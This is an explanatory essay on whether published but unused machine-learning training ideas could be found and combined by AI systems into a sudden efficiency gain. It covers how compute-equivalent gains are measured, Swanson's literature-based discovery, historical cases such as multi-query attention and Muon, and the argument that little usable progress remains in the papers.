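# Unused ideas in published AI research and whether AI could combine them into a sudden gain

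## What latent algorithmic progress is and how it is measured

Latent algorithmic progress is the improvement in AI training that developers could get from published ideas they do not yet use. Thousands of papers propose better ways to train language models, but the developers of leading systems adopt few of them. Many of the rest do not work or no longer matter, though some may be useful and simply untried. Language models can now read papers, write code and run experiments, which raises the question of whether they could search this literature, combine the ideas that work and produce a large gain in a short time.

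The wider term, algorithmic progress, covers any improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation. *AI software progress*, a collection of research from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, includes better data and training techniques in the term as well as better algorithms.

### Training runs, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During a training run, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens (pieces about the size of a short word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss is the average penalty for these predictions, and it is low when the model gave the actual next token a high probability.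 Researchers usually compute it on text that the model did not see in training.

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. A common approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a formula for that regularity is a scaling law. A much-used one comes from the "Chinchilla" study that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it as:

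L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grow. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because it comes from the unpredictability of text itself. For the one-billion-parameter model above, the formula gives a loss of about 2.58. If a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls as compute to the power of −1/6.5. Halving that part therefore takes about 90 times as much compute, which is why there is interest in better methods.

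### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose the usual method reaches a loss of 2.58 with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a new method reaches the same loss with half as much compute. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Its user can save half the compute, or use the full amount and get the loss that the old method would have reached with twice as much, about 2.49 according to the formula. Doubling efficiency therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.09, and a gain of 1.2 would lower it by less than 0.03. Gains that small are hard to detect because two runs of the same method that differ only in their random seed also end at slightly different losses (researchers call this variation the noise floor).

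Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the same quantity a "compute multiplier". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his example of a multiplier of 2, which lets a company score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) took the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as a fixed target and counted the operations needed to reach it. By 2019, reaching it took 44 times fewer operations. The term "compute-equivalent gain" came later, from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run. To calculate the gain, researchers measure a model's performance with and without the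 technique, estimate how much training compute the model would have needed to match the better result without the technique, and divide that estimate by the compute actually spent.

Davidson and colleagues could often establish only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the test on which it was measured, and they warn against reading such a number as a 20-fold improvement overall, since a calculator doesn't help with most tasks.

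The compute-equivalent gain also depends on the scale at which it is measured, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function. If method A with compute C performs as well as method B with compute C/f(C), then f is the compute-equivalent gain function from A to B. The single number that most people quote is the value of f at one chosen C. The function is roughly constant for some methods and grows with C for others, which are called scale-dependent improvements. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as efficient at reaching the harder target of 2.5. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods similarly, by comparing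 each with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one. It allows for methods that hurt performance at the baseline but help a great deal above it. Someone who tested published ideas only in small experiments would discard such a method.

The choice of reference matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, improve on an ordinary Transformer by a constant factor of 2. Measured against an LSTM, the same series of models appears to gain 63% a year as training budgets grow, even though the method is unchanged. Latent progress has to be measured against the recipe developers use now, because they may already have the gains that a method shows over a 2017 design.

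Researchers measure what one component contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove or replace that component, leave everything else unchanged, and train the model again. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could attain. A newer activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way to encode word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, differed by less than 5%. Replacing an old optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments) with the current standard reduced compute by a factor of 1.67, but they note that other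 researchers have nearly closed this gap by choosing better settings for the old one. Some of the gain measured in an ablation can therefore come from tuning one method better than the other.

Some useful inventions hardly register on this scale. FlashAttention, a way of organising the work on the chip, shortens training time without reducing the number of operations. Other changes mainly keep long training runs from failing. A developer would count both as progress, but a literature search limited to FLOP savings would miss them.

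### The four conditions

An idea is part of the latent stock if it meets four conditions:

1. It is published, in enough detail for others to carry it out.
2. Its gain is real on current models.
3. It is not in use in leading systems.
4. It works alongside the methods that are in use.

Suppose a paper describes a Transformer in which each layer reuses part of the attention pattern (the weights that determine which earlier tokens matter) from the layer below. The paper reports that a model with 100 million parameters reaches the usual loss with 20% less compute, a gain of 1.25. If the paper is kept as an internal company memo, or the results are released without the recipe, the idea isn't published in a form others can use. If the baseline was trained with a poor learning rate, tuning it properly would eliminate the gain. The gain may also be real at 100 million parameters but disappear at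 100 billion. Developers might already use the same method under another name, so adopting it would bring no further gain. Or the method may save compute by removing a redundancy between layers that another part of the current recipe already removes, so that it gives a gain of 1.25 on its own but none when added to that recipe.

Compatibility is a practical concern. The optimizer Adam makes Transformers more efficient, but Gundlach and colleagues note that the builders of most of the best LSTMs preferred other optimizers.

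*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) also describes a real case of an idea that went unused for years. The case comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to a fixed loss, at the level of the early language model GPT-2, in the shortest possible time. In November 2024, a contributor adapted a pattern of shortcut connections from a 2015 computer-vision design to the layers of a Transformer and cut the record from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes. Later records built on the change. The idea had been public for nine years but absent from this recipe. The example is modest because the model is small and the gain is only 8% in time on the clock, which does not show that a leading system would benefit. In 2023, no one could have known just from reading papers that this idea belonged to the stock of latent progress and thousands of others did not. It is easy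 to check whether an idea has been published, but it takes experiments to find out whether its gain is real and compatible with the rest of a recipe, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is already in use when developers keep their recipes private.

### What the term does not cover

Latent algorithmic progress is different from "hardware overhang", a term writers on AI have long used for a situation in which computers are more powerful than a task requires and only the algorithms are lacking. A better algorithm could then run on existing machines. Latent algorithmic progress is a surplus of ideas, and it can exist with or without a surplus of hardware, just as spare hardware can exist without unused ideas.

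The phrase "algorithmic overhang" sounds closer, but the pseudonymous blogger lsusr, who used it as a title, meant something else. In *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, lsusr argues that the obstacle to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is now a missing theoretical insight into how mammalian brains work, rather than data or hardware. The missing algorithm is therefore still undiscovered, rather than published and unused. Under the first post, *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a commenter objected that this is usually called a hardware overhang, and a reply, apparently by lsusr, accepted "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as the better description. The posts come closest to the idea of a latent stock in another reply, which allows that some of the insights may already lie "here and there in the haystack", though incomplete.

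Byrnes describes a related belief that any machine-learning method leaves room for a very large collection of efficiency improvements that will take many thousands of person-years to discover. Someone could believe this and still think that published research contains no unused improvements. A new combination of published ideas falls between undiscovered and published improvements, because only its parts have been published. It counts as latent progress here if the gain comes from combining those parts and doesn't require a further discovery.

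Secret methods are the third category to distinguish. Epoch AI points out in an essay on software progress that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. A method that one of them uses and hides is neither published nor unused, but it can still distort estimates of the stock of unused ideas. A paper's idea may look neglected when a leading laboratory has relied on it for years, and an outsider who then revives it will catch up with that laboratory without advancing the frontier.

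### Discontinuities

Judging whether AI could release the stock suddenly requires a measure of suddenness. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological history by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend implied, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. If an invention brings it to 800 today, it has risen by 200, or a hundred years of progress, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. The well-known AI system AlexNet was a jump of less than ten years in its competition's error rate, although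 the earlier trend covered only two years.

This measure depends on the past trend, which AI Impacts uses judgment to draw. The thresholds also suit slow technologies better than fast ones. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold every year, one of the estimates Epoch AI has collected, ten years of progress would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000. A jump equal to one or two years of progress in training efficiency could matter a great deal to developers and still fall far short of "moderate".

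A jump also differs from an acceleration. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each step comes a little faster than the last. Strictly speaking, this loop contains no discontinuity, though people living through it might find it hard to notice the difference.

### Three views and what divides them

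One view is that the published literature contains many unused ideas, and that a system that could read and combine them all would produce much of the possible gain at once. A second view is that little usable progress is left in the papers, because developers quickly approach the best that a given kind of model allows and adopt what works along the way. Cunningham and Shetty set out a third view, in which each new generation of AI makes the improvements within its reach and then runs into diminishing returns, so the gain comes once per generation.

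The questions that divide them are these:

- Did past progress come from many small ideas or from a few large changes?
- Do published improvements survive when other people retest them, in other code and on larger models?
- Do improvements that work separately still add up when a developer combines them?
- Can language models pick out the combinations that will work, among the enormous number that will not?
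- How much compute and time does it take to test them?

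## The case that published papers hold a large unused stock

The idea that published papers contain unnoticed discoveries comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings but that nobody has drawn. Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A affects C. But specialists mostly read within their specialty, so the link can go unnoticed for years.

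In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a review of the first ten years of this work, Swanson and Smalheiser call two literatures "noninteractive" if neither cites the other and no other paper cites them together. The term describes only the printed record, since somebody may have noticed a connection between the two literatures and never written it down. Swanson and Smalheiser expect such gaps to multiply because specialties split whenever they grow too large to follow, and the possible connections between the resulting specialties increase much faster than the number of papers.

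### Fish oil and magnesium

Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, a search on the disease found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Swanson then searched for papers on those properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He inferred that fish oil might help the patients, and he could not find that suggestion anywhere in print.

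A clinical trial partly supported Swanson's prediction. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which, and researchers timed how long cold took to stop blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold no longer set off an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson and Smalheiser fairly count this as a successful prediction, though the trial was small. The clinicians may also have reached the idea without Swanson, since the reason they gave for the trial was the effect of fish oil's fatty acids on blood vessels.

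His second case, from 1988, linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate topics. One was spreading depression, a wave of disturbed activity across the surface of the brain. This wave may play a part in migraine, and magnesium can inhibit it. By the time of the ten-year review, more than twelve research groups had reported low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when they took supplements.

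The later evidence is more mixed than that tally suggests. *Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) lists eight reviews of the trials, three of which found no clear benefit. Infusions during an attack look promising, with favourable results in ten of twelve trials. But Swanson's hypothesis was about deficiency, and the natural test of it is whether magnesium taken by mouth prevents attacks. A 2016 analysis of ten trials of oral magnesium found fewer and milder attacks, while a 2019 review concluded that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works in adults. Trials have still not settled whether the link holds, almost four decades after it was published.

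In an example that turned out worse, Swanson and Smalheiser suggested that antioxidant activity might explain why women who took oestrogen seemed to develop Alzheimer's disease less often. In 2003 a randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative Memory Study, found that oestrogen combined with progestin roughly doubled the risk of dementia in women aged 65 and over. Swanson and Smalheiser had proposed an explanation for a benefit that did not exist, at least for those women and that treatment.

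### What became of literature-based discovery

Swanson and Smalheiser turned their method into a program called Arrowsmith. The user names two topics. The program collects the titles of papers on each, discards about 5,000 uninformative words, and lists the words that both sets of titles share. A person who knows the subject then decides whether any of the matches makes sense.

The research field that developed around such tools, literature-based discovery, has produced far more methods than discoveries. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners writing for the OECD, count 1,928 publications on the subject up to 2021, but only about 25 specific hypotheses from its leading groups. Experiments have confirmed some of these hypotheses. Few biomedical scientists use the tools, partly because doing so takes training. The practitioners also say that hypotheses further from current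 knowledge are more interesting but less likely to be true.

Candidate links are easy to produce. For *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004), Wren built a network of 112,805 biomedical terms from almost 13 million records. Only 0.2% of all possible pairs of terms, about 10.9 million, appeared together in a record. But a few terms, such as "blood", connect to so many others that a typical term can be linked to most of the network through one intermediate term. Wren concludes that the hard part is judging which links deserve attention.

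The best recent success is baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI searched its database of published findings for existing medicines that might treat COVID-19, and within two days had cut 378 candidates to six, including baricitinib. A clinical trial followed, and American regulators authorised the drug's emergency use that November. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) describes this case but concludes that such discoveries remain rare, even though Elicit sells AI tools for searching papers and would benefit from a more optimistic conclusion.

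### The argument for AI

Swanson's readers were people using a keyword program, whereas a language model can read the papers themselves, and far more of them. NeurIPS, one of several large machine-learning conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. A researcher who spent an hour on each would need two and a half years of full-time work. At 15,000 tokens each, the papers total about 75 million tokens. Many copies of a model working in parallel could process them in hours, though no single copy would have them all in its context window at once.

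In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to read every machine-learning paper ever written, study every experiment their laboratory has run, and develop better intuitions than any human. He describes an intern at a leading laboratory who kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher who told the intern that the results were already predictable. A model that had read the whole literature might avoid unnecessary experiments in the same way. Aschenbrenner also stresses how simple some major advances were. Residual connections, which made very deep networks trainable, replace f(x) with f(x) + x. If such small changes could matter so much, papers that few people read may contain others like them.

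He predicts a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within about a year, but his case rests mostly on some 100 million automated researchers doing new work. He doesn't estimate how much they would find in existing papers.

Aschenbrenner also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most academics did not work on language models, and that those who did often compared their methods with badly tuned baselines, so nobody knows whether the methods help. This reply gives some support to the idea of an unused stock, since there could be real improvements among the results that laboratories have had no reason to trust. But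 it also means that the papers lack the information needed to identify those improvements, so a model that had read every paper would still have to run the comparisons again.

The case for a large jump is that many small gains could multiply into a big one. Suppose the literature holds 50 unused ideas, each of which cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.05. If the gains multiply, together they cut it by a factor of 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5. At a threefold improvement per year, that is a little over two years of progress. Each idea alone would be too small for most researchers to notice. Academics also have little career incentive to combine the ideas. They usually compare one new method with a standard recipe, publish the result and move on, and few become known for combining 50 of other people's small gains.

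A commenter on a post about how suddenly AI will advance, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reached a similar expectation from the history of AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. The commenter, who claimed no expertise, argued that AlphaGo's main components had all been public for years and that DeepMind's achievement was to join them: "Combining N existing things in the right way is not incremental". The commenter thought general AI might arrive the same way, once some well-funded group combines pieces the field has already worked out. The comment was about a human organisation rather than a model that reads papers, and it allowed that the work might look gradual from inside.

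The dates weaken AlphaGo as an example of unused ideas, because its last major piece was recent. Researchers had used its search method in Go programs since 2006, but the first strong results from deep neural networks that predict expert moves came out in December 2014, less than a year before AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. One of those results came from a team that included DeepMind researchers.

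The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed something closer to an automated version of Swanson's method. As Elicit describes it, a model would continually draw pairs of concepts from its memory and look for links between them, while a second model discarded the poor links and returned the rest to memory. Most pairs would lead nowhere, so the process would be expensive to run. A search for training methods would cost even more, because the second model could not reliably recognise a good idea without an experiment.

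### Three ideas that waited

If good ideas go unused for long periods, the history of language models should include examples. Three candidates are multi-query attention, online softmax and the mathematics behind the Muon optimizer.

**Multi-query attention.** While a model writes, it stores "keys" and "values" for every earlier token and uses them to determine which tokens are relevant. The chip has to read this whole store from memory for each new token. In a standard Transformer, each attention head (one of many units that look back over the text in parallel) has its own keys and values. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, published in November 2019, Noam Shazeer of Google proposed that all the heads share one set. In his translation test, this made the decoder, the part that writes the output, about twelve times faster per token but slightly reduced quality.

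Google used the method in its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM in April 2022. Others widely adopted it in 2023, mostly through a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released that July, has 64 heads but 8 sets of keys and values. For a text of 4,096 tokens, this shrinks the stored keys and values from about 10.7 to 1.3 gigabytes.

Nobody at Google had overlooked the idea. In 2019 few companies offered large language models to the public, so cheaper text generation had little value. It became valuable as models grew, texts got longer and audiences expanded. A system with perfect recall of the literature could have found Shazeer's paper the week it came out and had no pressing use for it. The method also doesn't reduce training compute, so its value by the measure in the previous section is zero or slightly negative.

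**Online softmax.** Attention turns relevance scores into weights with a function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. To keep the numbers from overflowing, software first subtracts the largest score, which seems to require having all the scores at hand before it starts. Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein of Nvidia showed in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (May 2018) how to avoid this. The program keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running total, d. When a new score x arrives, the new maximum m′ is the larger of m and x, and the new total is:

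d′ = d · e^(m − m′) + e^(x − m′)

The first term rescales the old total to the new maximum, so the chip can work through the scores in blocks without storing the full table.

The trick made softmax itself up to 1.3 times as fast, a modest gain. Four years later, in May 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues made it part of FlashAttention. They sized the blocks to fit the chip's small, fast memory and recomputed scores when needed instead of storing them. PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, included FlashAttention in March 2023.

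Much of the delay occurred because the table was small until models began to handle longer texts. It has 262,144 entries per head for a text of 512 tokens and 67 million for one of 8,192. Somebody also had to write the difficult low-level code. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google had published a similar way to save memory in December 2021, but without the gain in speed. Two groups reached nearly the same solution within six months, probably because the problem had become pressing.

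Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced the **Muon** optimizer in October 2024, in the NanoGPT speedrun described in the previous section. An optimizer typically averages recent corrections to each grid of parameters into a matrix, M. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ gives the update's strength in each of several independent directions, a few of which usually dominate. Muon instead uses approximately UVᵀ, which gives all the directions about equal strength.

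Calculating U and V exactly is slow on a GPU. Muon avoids the calculation by scaling M down until no strength exceeds 1 and then repeating a simple step several times. The basic version is:

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each repetition moves the strengths closer to 1. A strength of 0.2, for example, becomes 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and then 0.94. Jordan used a faster variant with an extra term. The step needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly.

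Mathematicians had published this procedure by 1971. David Carlson and colleagues trained neural networks with closely related updates in 2015, and Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, reduces to the same update if it keeps no memory of earlier steps. This comes close to Swanson's pattern, since one literature contained a way to equalise a matrix with little computation and another contained reasons to want equalised updates. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

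Of the three cases, this one best supports the idea of an unused stock. GPUs that multiply low-precision matrices quickly were common by about 2020, so hardware is unlikely to explain the wait of roughly four years after that. The delay may be partly because researchers had seen many new optimizers fail to replace Adam, the standard one, and had little patience for another. The speedrun let Jordan test his with little compute against a recipe that others had already tuned heavily.

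Even so, the case shows that an unused idea existed in 2020, which is weak evidence of how many remain now. Ideas can be dated this way only after people pick them up, so there is no such record for useful ideas that are still unused, or for the far more numerous ones that aren't worth using.

### A preprint from 2011

In 2026 a language model appears to have found and used a forgotten result, though in mathematics rather than AI research. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work, though Epoch AI calls this analysis preliminary. Models are allowed to look up mathematics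 papers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

The episode fits Swanson's idea well, because the result had been public for about fifteen years and an expert with good reason to know of it did not. The same model solved none of FrontierMath's open problems, which no human has solved either. It made some new observations on one of them, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and thought them relatively uninteresting.

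Such a find is easier to use in mathematics than in model training, mainly because results are easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof in seconds or minutes, and a proved theorem stays true when combined with other theorems or applied to larger numbers. FrontierMath requires only a final answer, not a proof, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. Even this check depends on a sound answer key, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that a revision in June corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

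A training method can't be checked that way. Training the billion-parameter model from the previous section once would take a top-end GPU about three and a half days, and the result, unlike a theorem, might not hold in a larger model or with a different training recipe. GPT-5.4 Pro also started with an exact question, which made it clear what a useful paper would look like. Somebody searching for better training methods has only a general aim, which thousands of papers already claim to meet.

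## The case that little usable progress is left in the papers

Most published training methods may go unused because they add nothing to what developers already do. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a debate that predates language models. One side thinks people working on a machine-learning task very quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other thinks there are still thousands of person-years of improvements to find, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first view and thinks the history of language models supports it.

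He loosely associates that school with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who made a bold version of the claim in 2018. Christiano imagined giving graduate students from 1990 a big budget and the computers, programming tools and data of 2017, but none of its AI. He found it plausible that 20 good students could come close to the best results of 2017 within three years. That is 60 person-years of work to nearly match what the field had achieved in 27 years. If he is right, most of the papers from those years were unnecessary or easy to reinvent once the hardware was good enough. In that case, developers already use the ideas that matter, and a language model that searched all the papers would turn up no important unused ones.

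### Five categories of progress

Byrnes bases his case on a rough accounting of what has improved in language models since 2018. He begins with the core learning algorithm, meaning the architecture, the optimizer and similar choices. Two changes here were very large: the Transformer itself, and the correction that came with the Chinchilla study in 2022, when researchers realised that their models had been too large for the amount of training text.

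Byrnes puts everything else in this category at less than a factor of 10. Mixture-of-experts models contribute a factor of 2, or perhaps 3 in their most refined form. Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together contribute less than 1.5, and Byrnes allows another 2 for newer methods such as Muon. The upper figures multiply to 9. A tenfold gain over eight years is about 30% a year, far below the fourfold annual gain that Dario Amodei has suggested.

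The Chinchilla correction seems to count against the first school, because almost everybody had a basic setting wrong for years. Byrnes replies that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it soon after that. Finding it also took a series of expensive runs, so nobody could have found it by reading existing papers.

His second category is methods for handling long texts, including multi-query attention and its later variants, and YaRN, which adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to long ones. A commenter on the post notes that YaRN extended the context window of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024, from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in only 2,000 training steps. Byrnes thinks these methods are probably very important but doesn't know how to quantify their importance.

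The third category is optimization for particular hardware, such as FlashAttention or storing numbers with fewer bits. Byrnes thinks such work might bring a 20-fold saving over a careless first version, and perhaps a threefold one even months later. But these savings are limited, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. According to figures collected by a commenter, training reached 46% of peak speed for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, on 16,000 GPUs. At the same numerical precision, perfect use of the chips would therefore have made Llama's training only about two and a half times as fast.

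Byrnes suspects that Amodei's higher figure partly comes from counting this work twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and that share drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. The company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who also counts the new chips in full would be counting that gain twice.

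Better data is the fourth category. Companies filter out poor text, pay experts to write training material, and use existing models to produce new text or to teach smaller models (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) attributes most of the recent gains to data. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, efficiency would have improved roughly a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts that the differences between the two designs could explain that much.

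If Ho is right about data, a search through papers would yield less. A paper can describe a good way to filter text, but it can't supply the answers that companies pay experts to write. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute but doesn't improve on the best models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, but only because Google had already trained BERT.

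Byrnes's last category is for changes that he doesn't think can be expressed as efficiency, such as training on human feedback, training models to reason at length, and adding images or tools. A commenter objects that many of them can be, since a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on tests of science and mathematics. The objection seems right if researchers measure efficiency by what a model can do. Byrnes's low figure applies only to the core algorithm, so the papers could still contain valuable unused ideas about how to train models to reason.

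### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Byrnes checked his accounting against nanochat, a small open codebase for training language models by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, compares its cost with that of GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI used 32 chips for 168 hours at about $8 per chip-hour, or $43,000. By January 2026 nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours on a machine that rents for $24 an hour, or $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

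6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

Karpathy attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper computing, because the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by about 30% a year for seven years (1.3⁷ is a little over 6). He attributes a factor of 5 to the core algorithm, 2.5 to optimization and 8 to better data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas Karpathy used a carefully filtered collection of educational pages.

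Only the 6 comes from a separate measurement. The other three numbers are guesses that have to multiply to 100, and 10 × 2.5 × 4 would fit equally well. The check shows that Byrnes's account can fit the total, but so can one in which algorithms mattered twice as much. Byrnes says that he wrote the post quickly, did not check the split in detail, and has no experience of training language models.

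Later results from nanochat partly support both sides. The leaderboard in *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) shows the record training time falling from 2.76 to 2.02 hours in March 2026, in an entry described as a switch to a dataset from Nvidia. This 1.37-fold speedup came mostly from the data, though the earlier run had also overshot the target score by more. That fits Byrnes's view that data matters a great deal. But Nvidia's dataset was public, so a well-tuned recipe had still been missing a published improvement. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that 20 tweaks found by Karpathy's AI research agent made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Gains of this size show that the recipe could still be improved, but they are also about what one would expect if little improvement was left.

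Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than Byrnes's. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates gains of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed, which would compound to 43-fold over eight years rather than 10-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* finds that better algorithms for image recognition contributed as much as a doubling of compute every nine months. Byrnes acknowledges that image recognition might be different and says he did not look into it.

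### Why cheap gains should be gone

Even if Byrnes's figure is right, slow progress in the past doesn't prove that little remains. His accounting covers only ideas that developers adopted, so it leaves out any untested idea in an obscure paper. The first school therefore also has to argue that developers have already looked for such ideas, and it can point to the laboratories' incentives to do so.

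For a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of just 1.05 would save about $48 million a year, enough to pay a team of engineers to read papers and test the ideas full-time. The laboratories have the money to hire such teams, and they compete with one another. Academics and hobbyists also search the same literature, at no cost to the laboratories. If public papers contained large gains that were cheap to confirm, someone should have found and used them by now. Ho makes a similar point about innovations that would greatly improve models without more training compute: if they were easy to find, "why haven't we found these innovations already?"

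Laboratories seem to adopt an idea quickly once there is convincing evidence for it, which supports this argument. Muon's long delay came before the speedrun showed that it worked, and a large developer adopted it the following year. Laboratories may be much slower to produce such evidence for the thousands of ideas that have none.

Showing that an idea works takes compute, which is scarce even at a rich laboratory because tests compete with training runs and paying customers. In the example above, suppose that one candidate in 100 works. If a convincing test costs $100,000, each success costs $10 million and the search pays for itself several times over. If the test costs $1 million, each success costs $100 million, and a sensible laboratory would not pursue a 5% gain. Small tests are cheap (a five-minute nanochat run costs about $2), but Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance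 capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

Attention is also scarce. A lab can hire more engineers to read papers, but a few senior people still decide which ideas to risk in a large run, and each added idea makes a failed run harder to diagnose.

The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that large gains that are cheap to confirm remain unused, but a weak reason to doubt that small gains that are expensive to confirm do. It also depends on the success rate staying at today's level. Suppose an AI system could raise the share of candidates that work from one in 100 to one in 20. At $1 million per test, each success would then cost $20 million, and the 5% gain would become worth pursuing, even for a laboratory that may have been right to ignore the literature in 2023.

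### What laboratories keep to themselves

Outsiders have trouble judging how much usable progress is left in the papers because they can't see what the laboratories have tried. Amodei writes that every leading AI company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and very occasionally of about 10. He doesn't say what they are or how many came from other people's papers.

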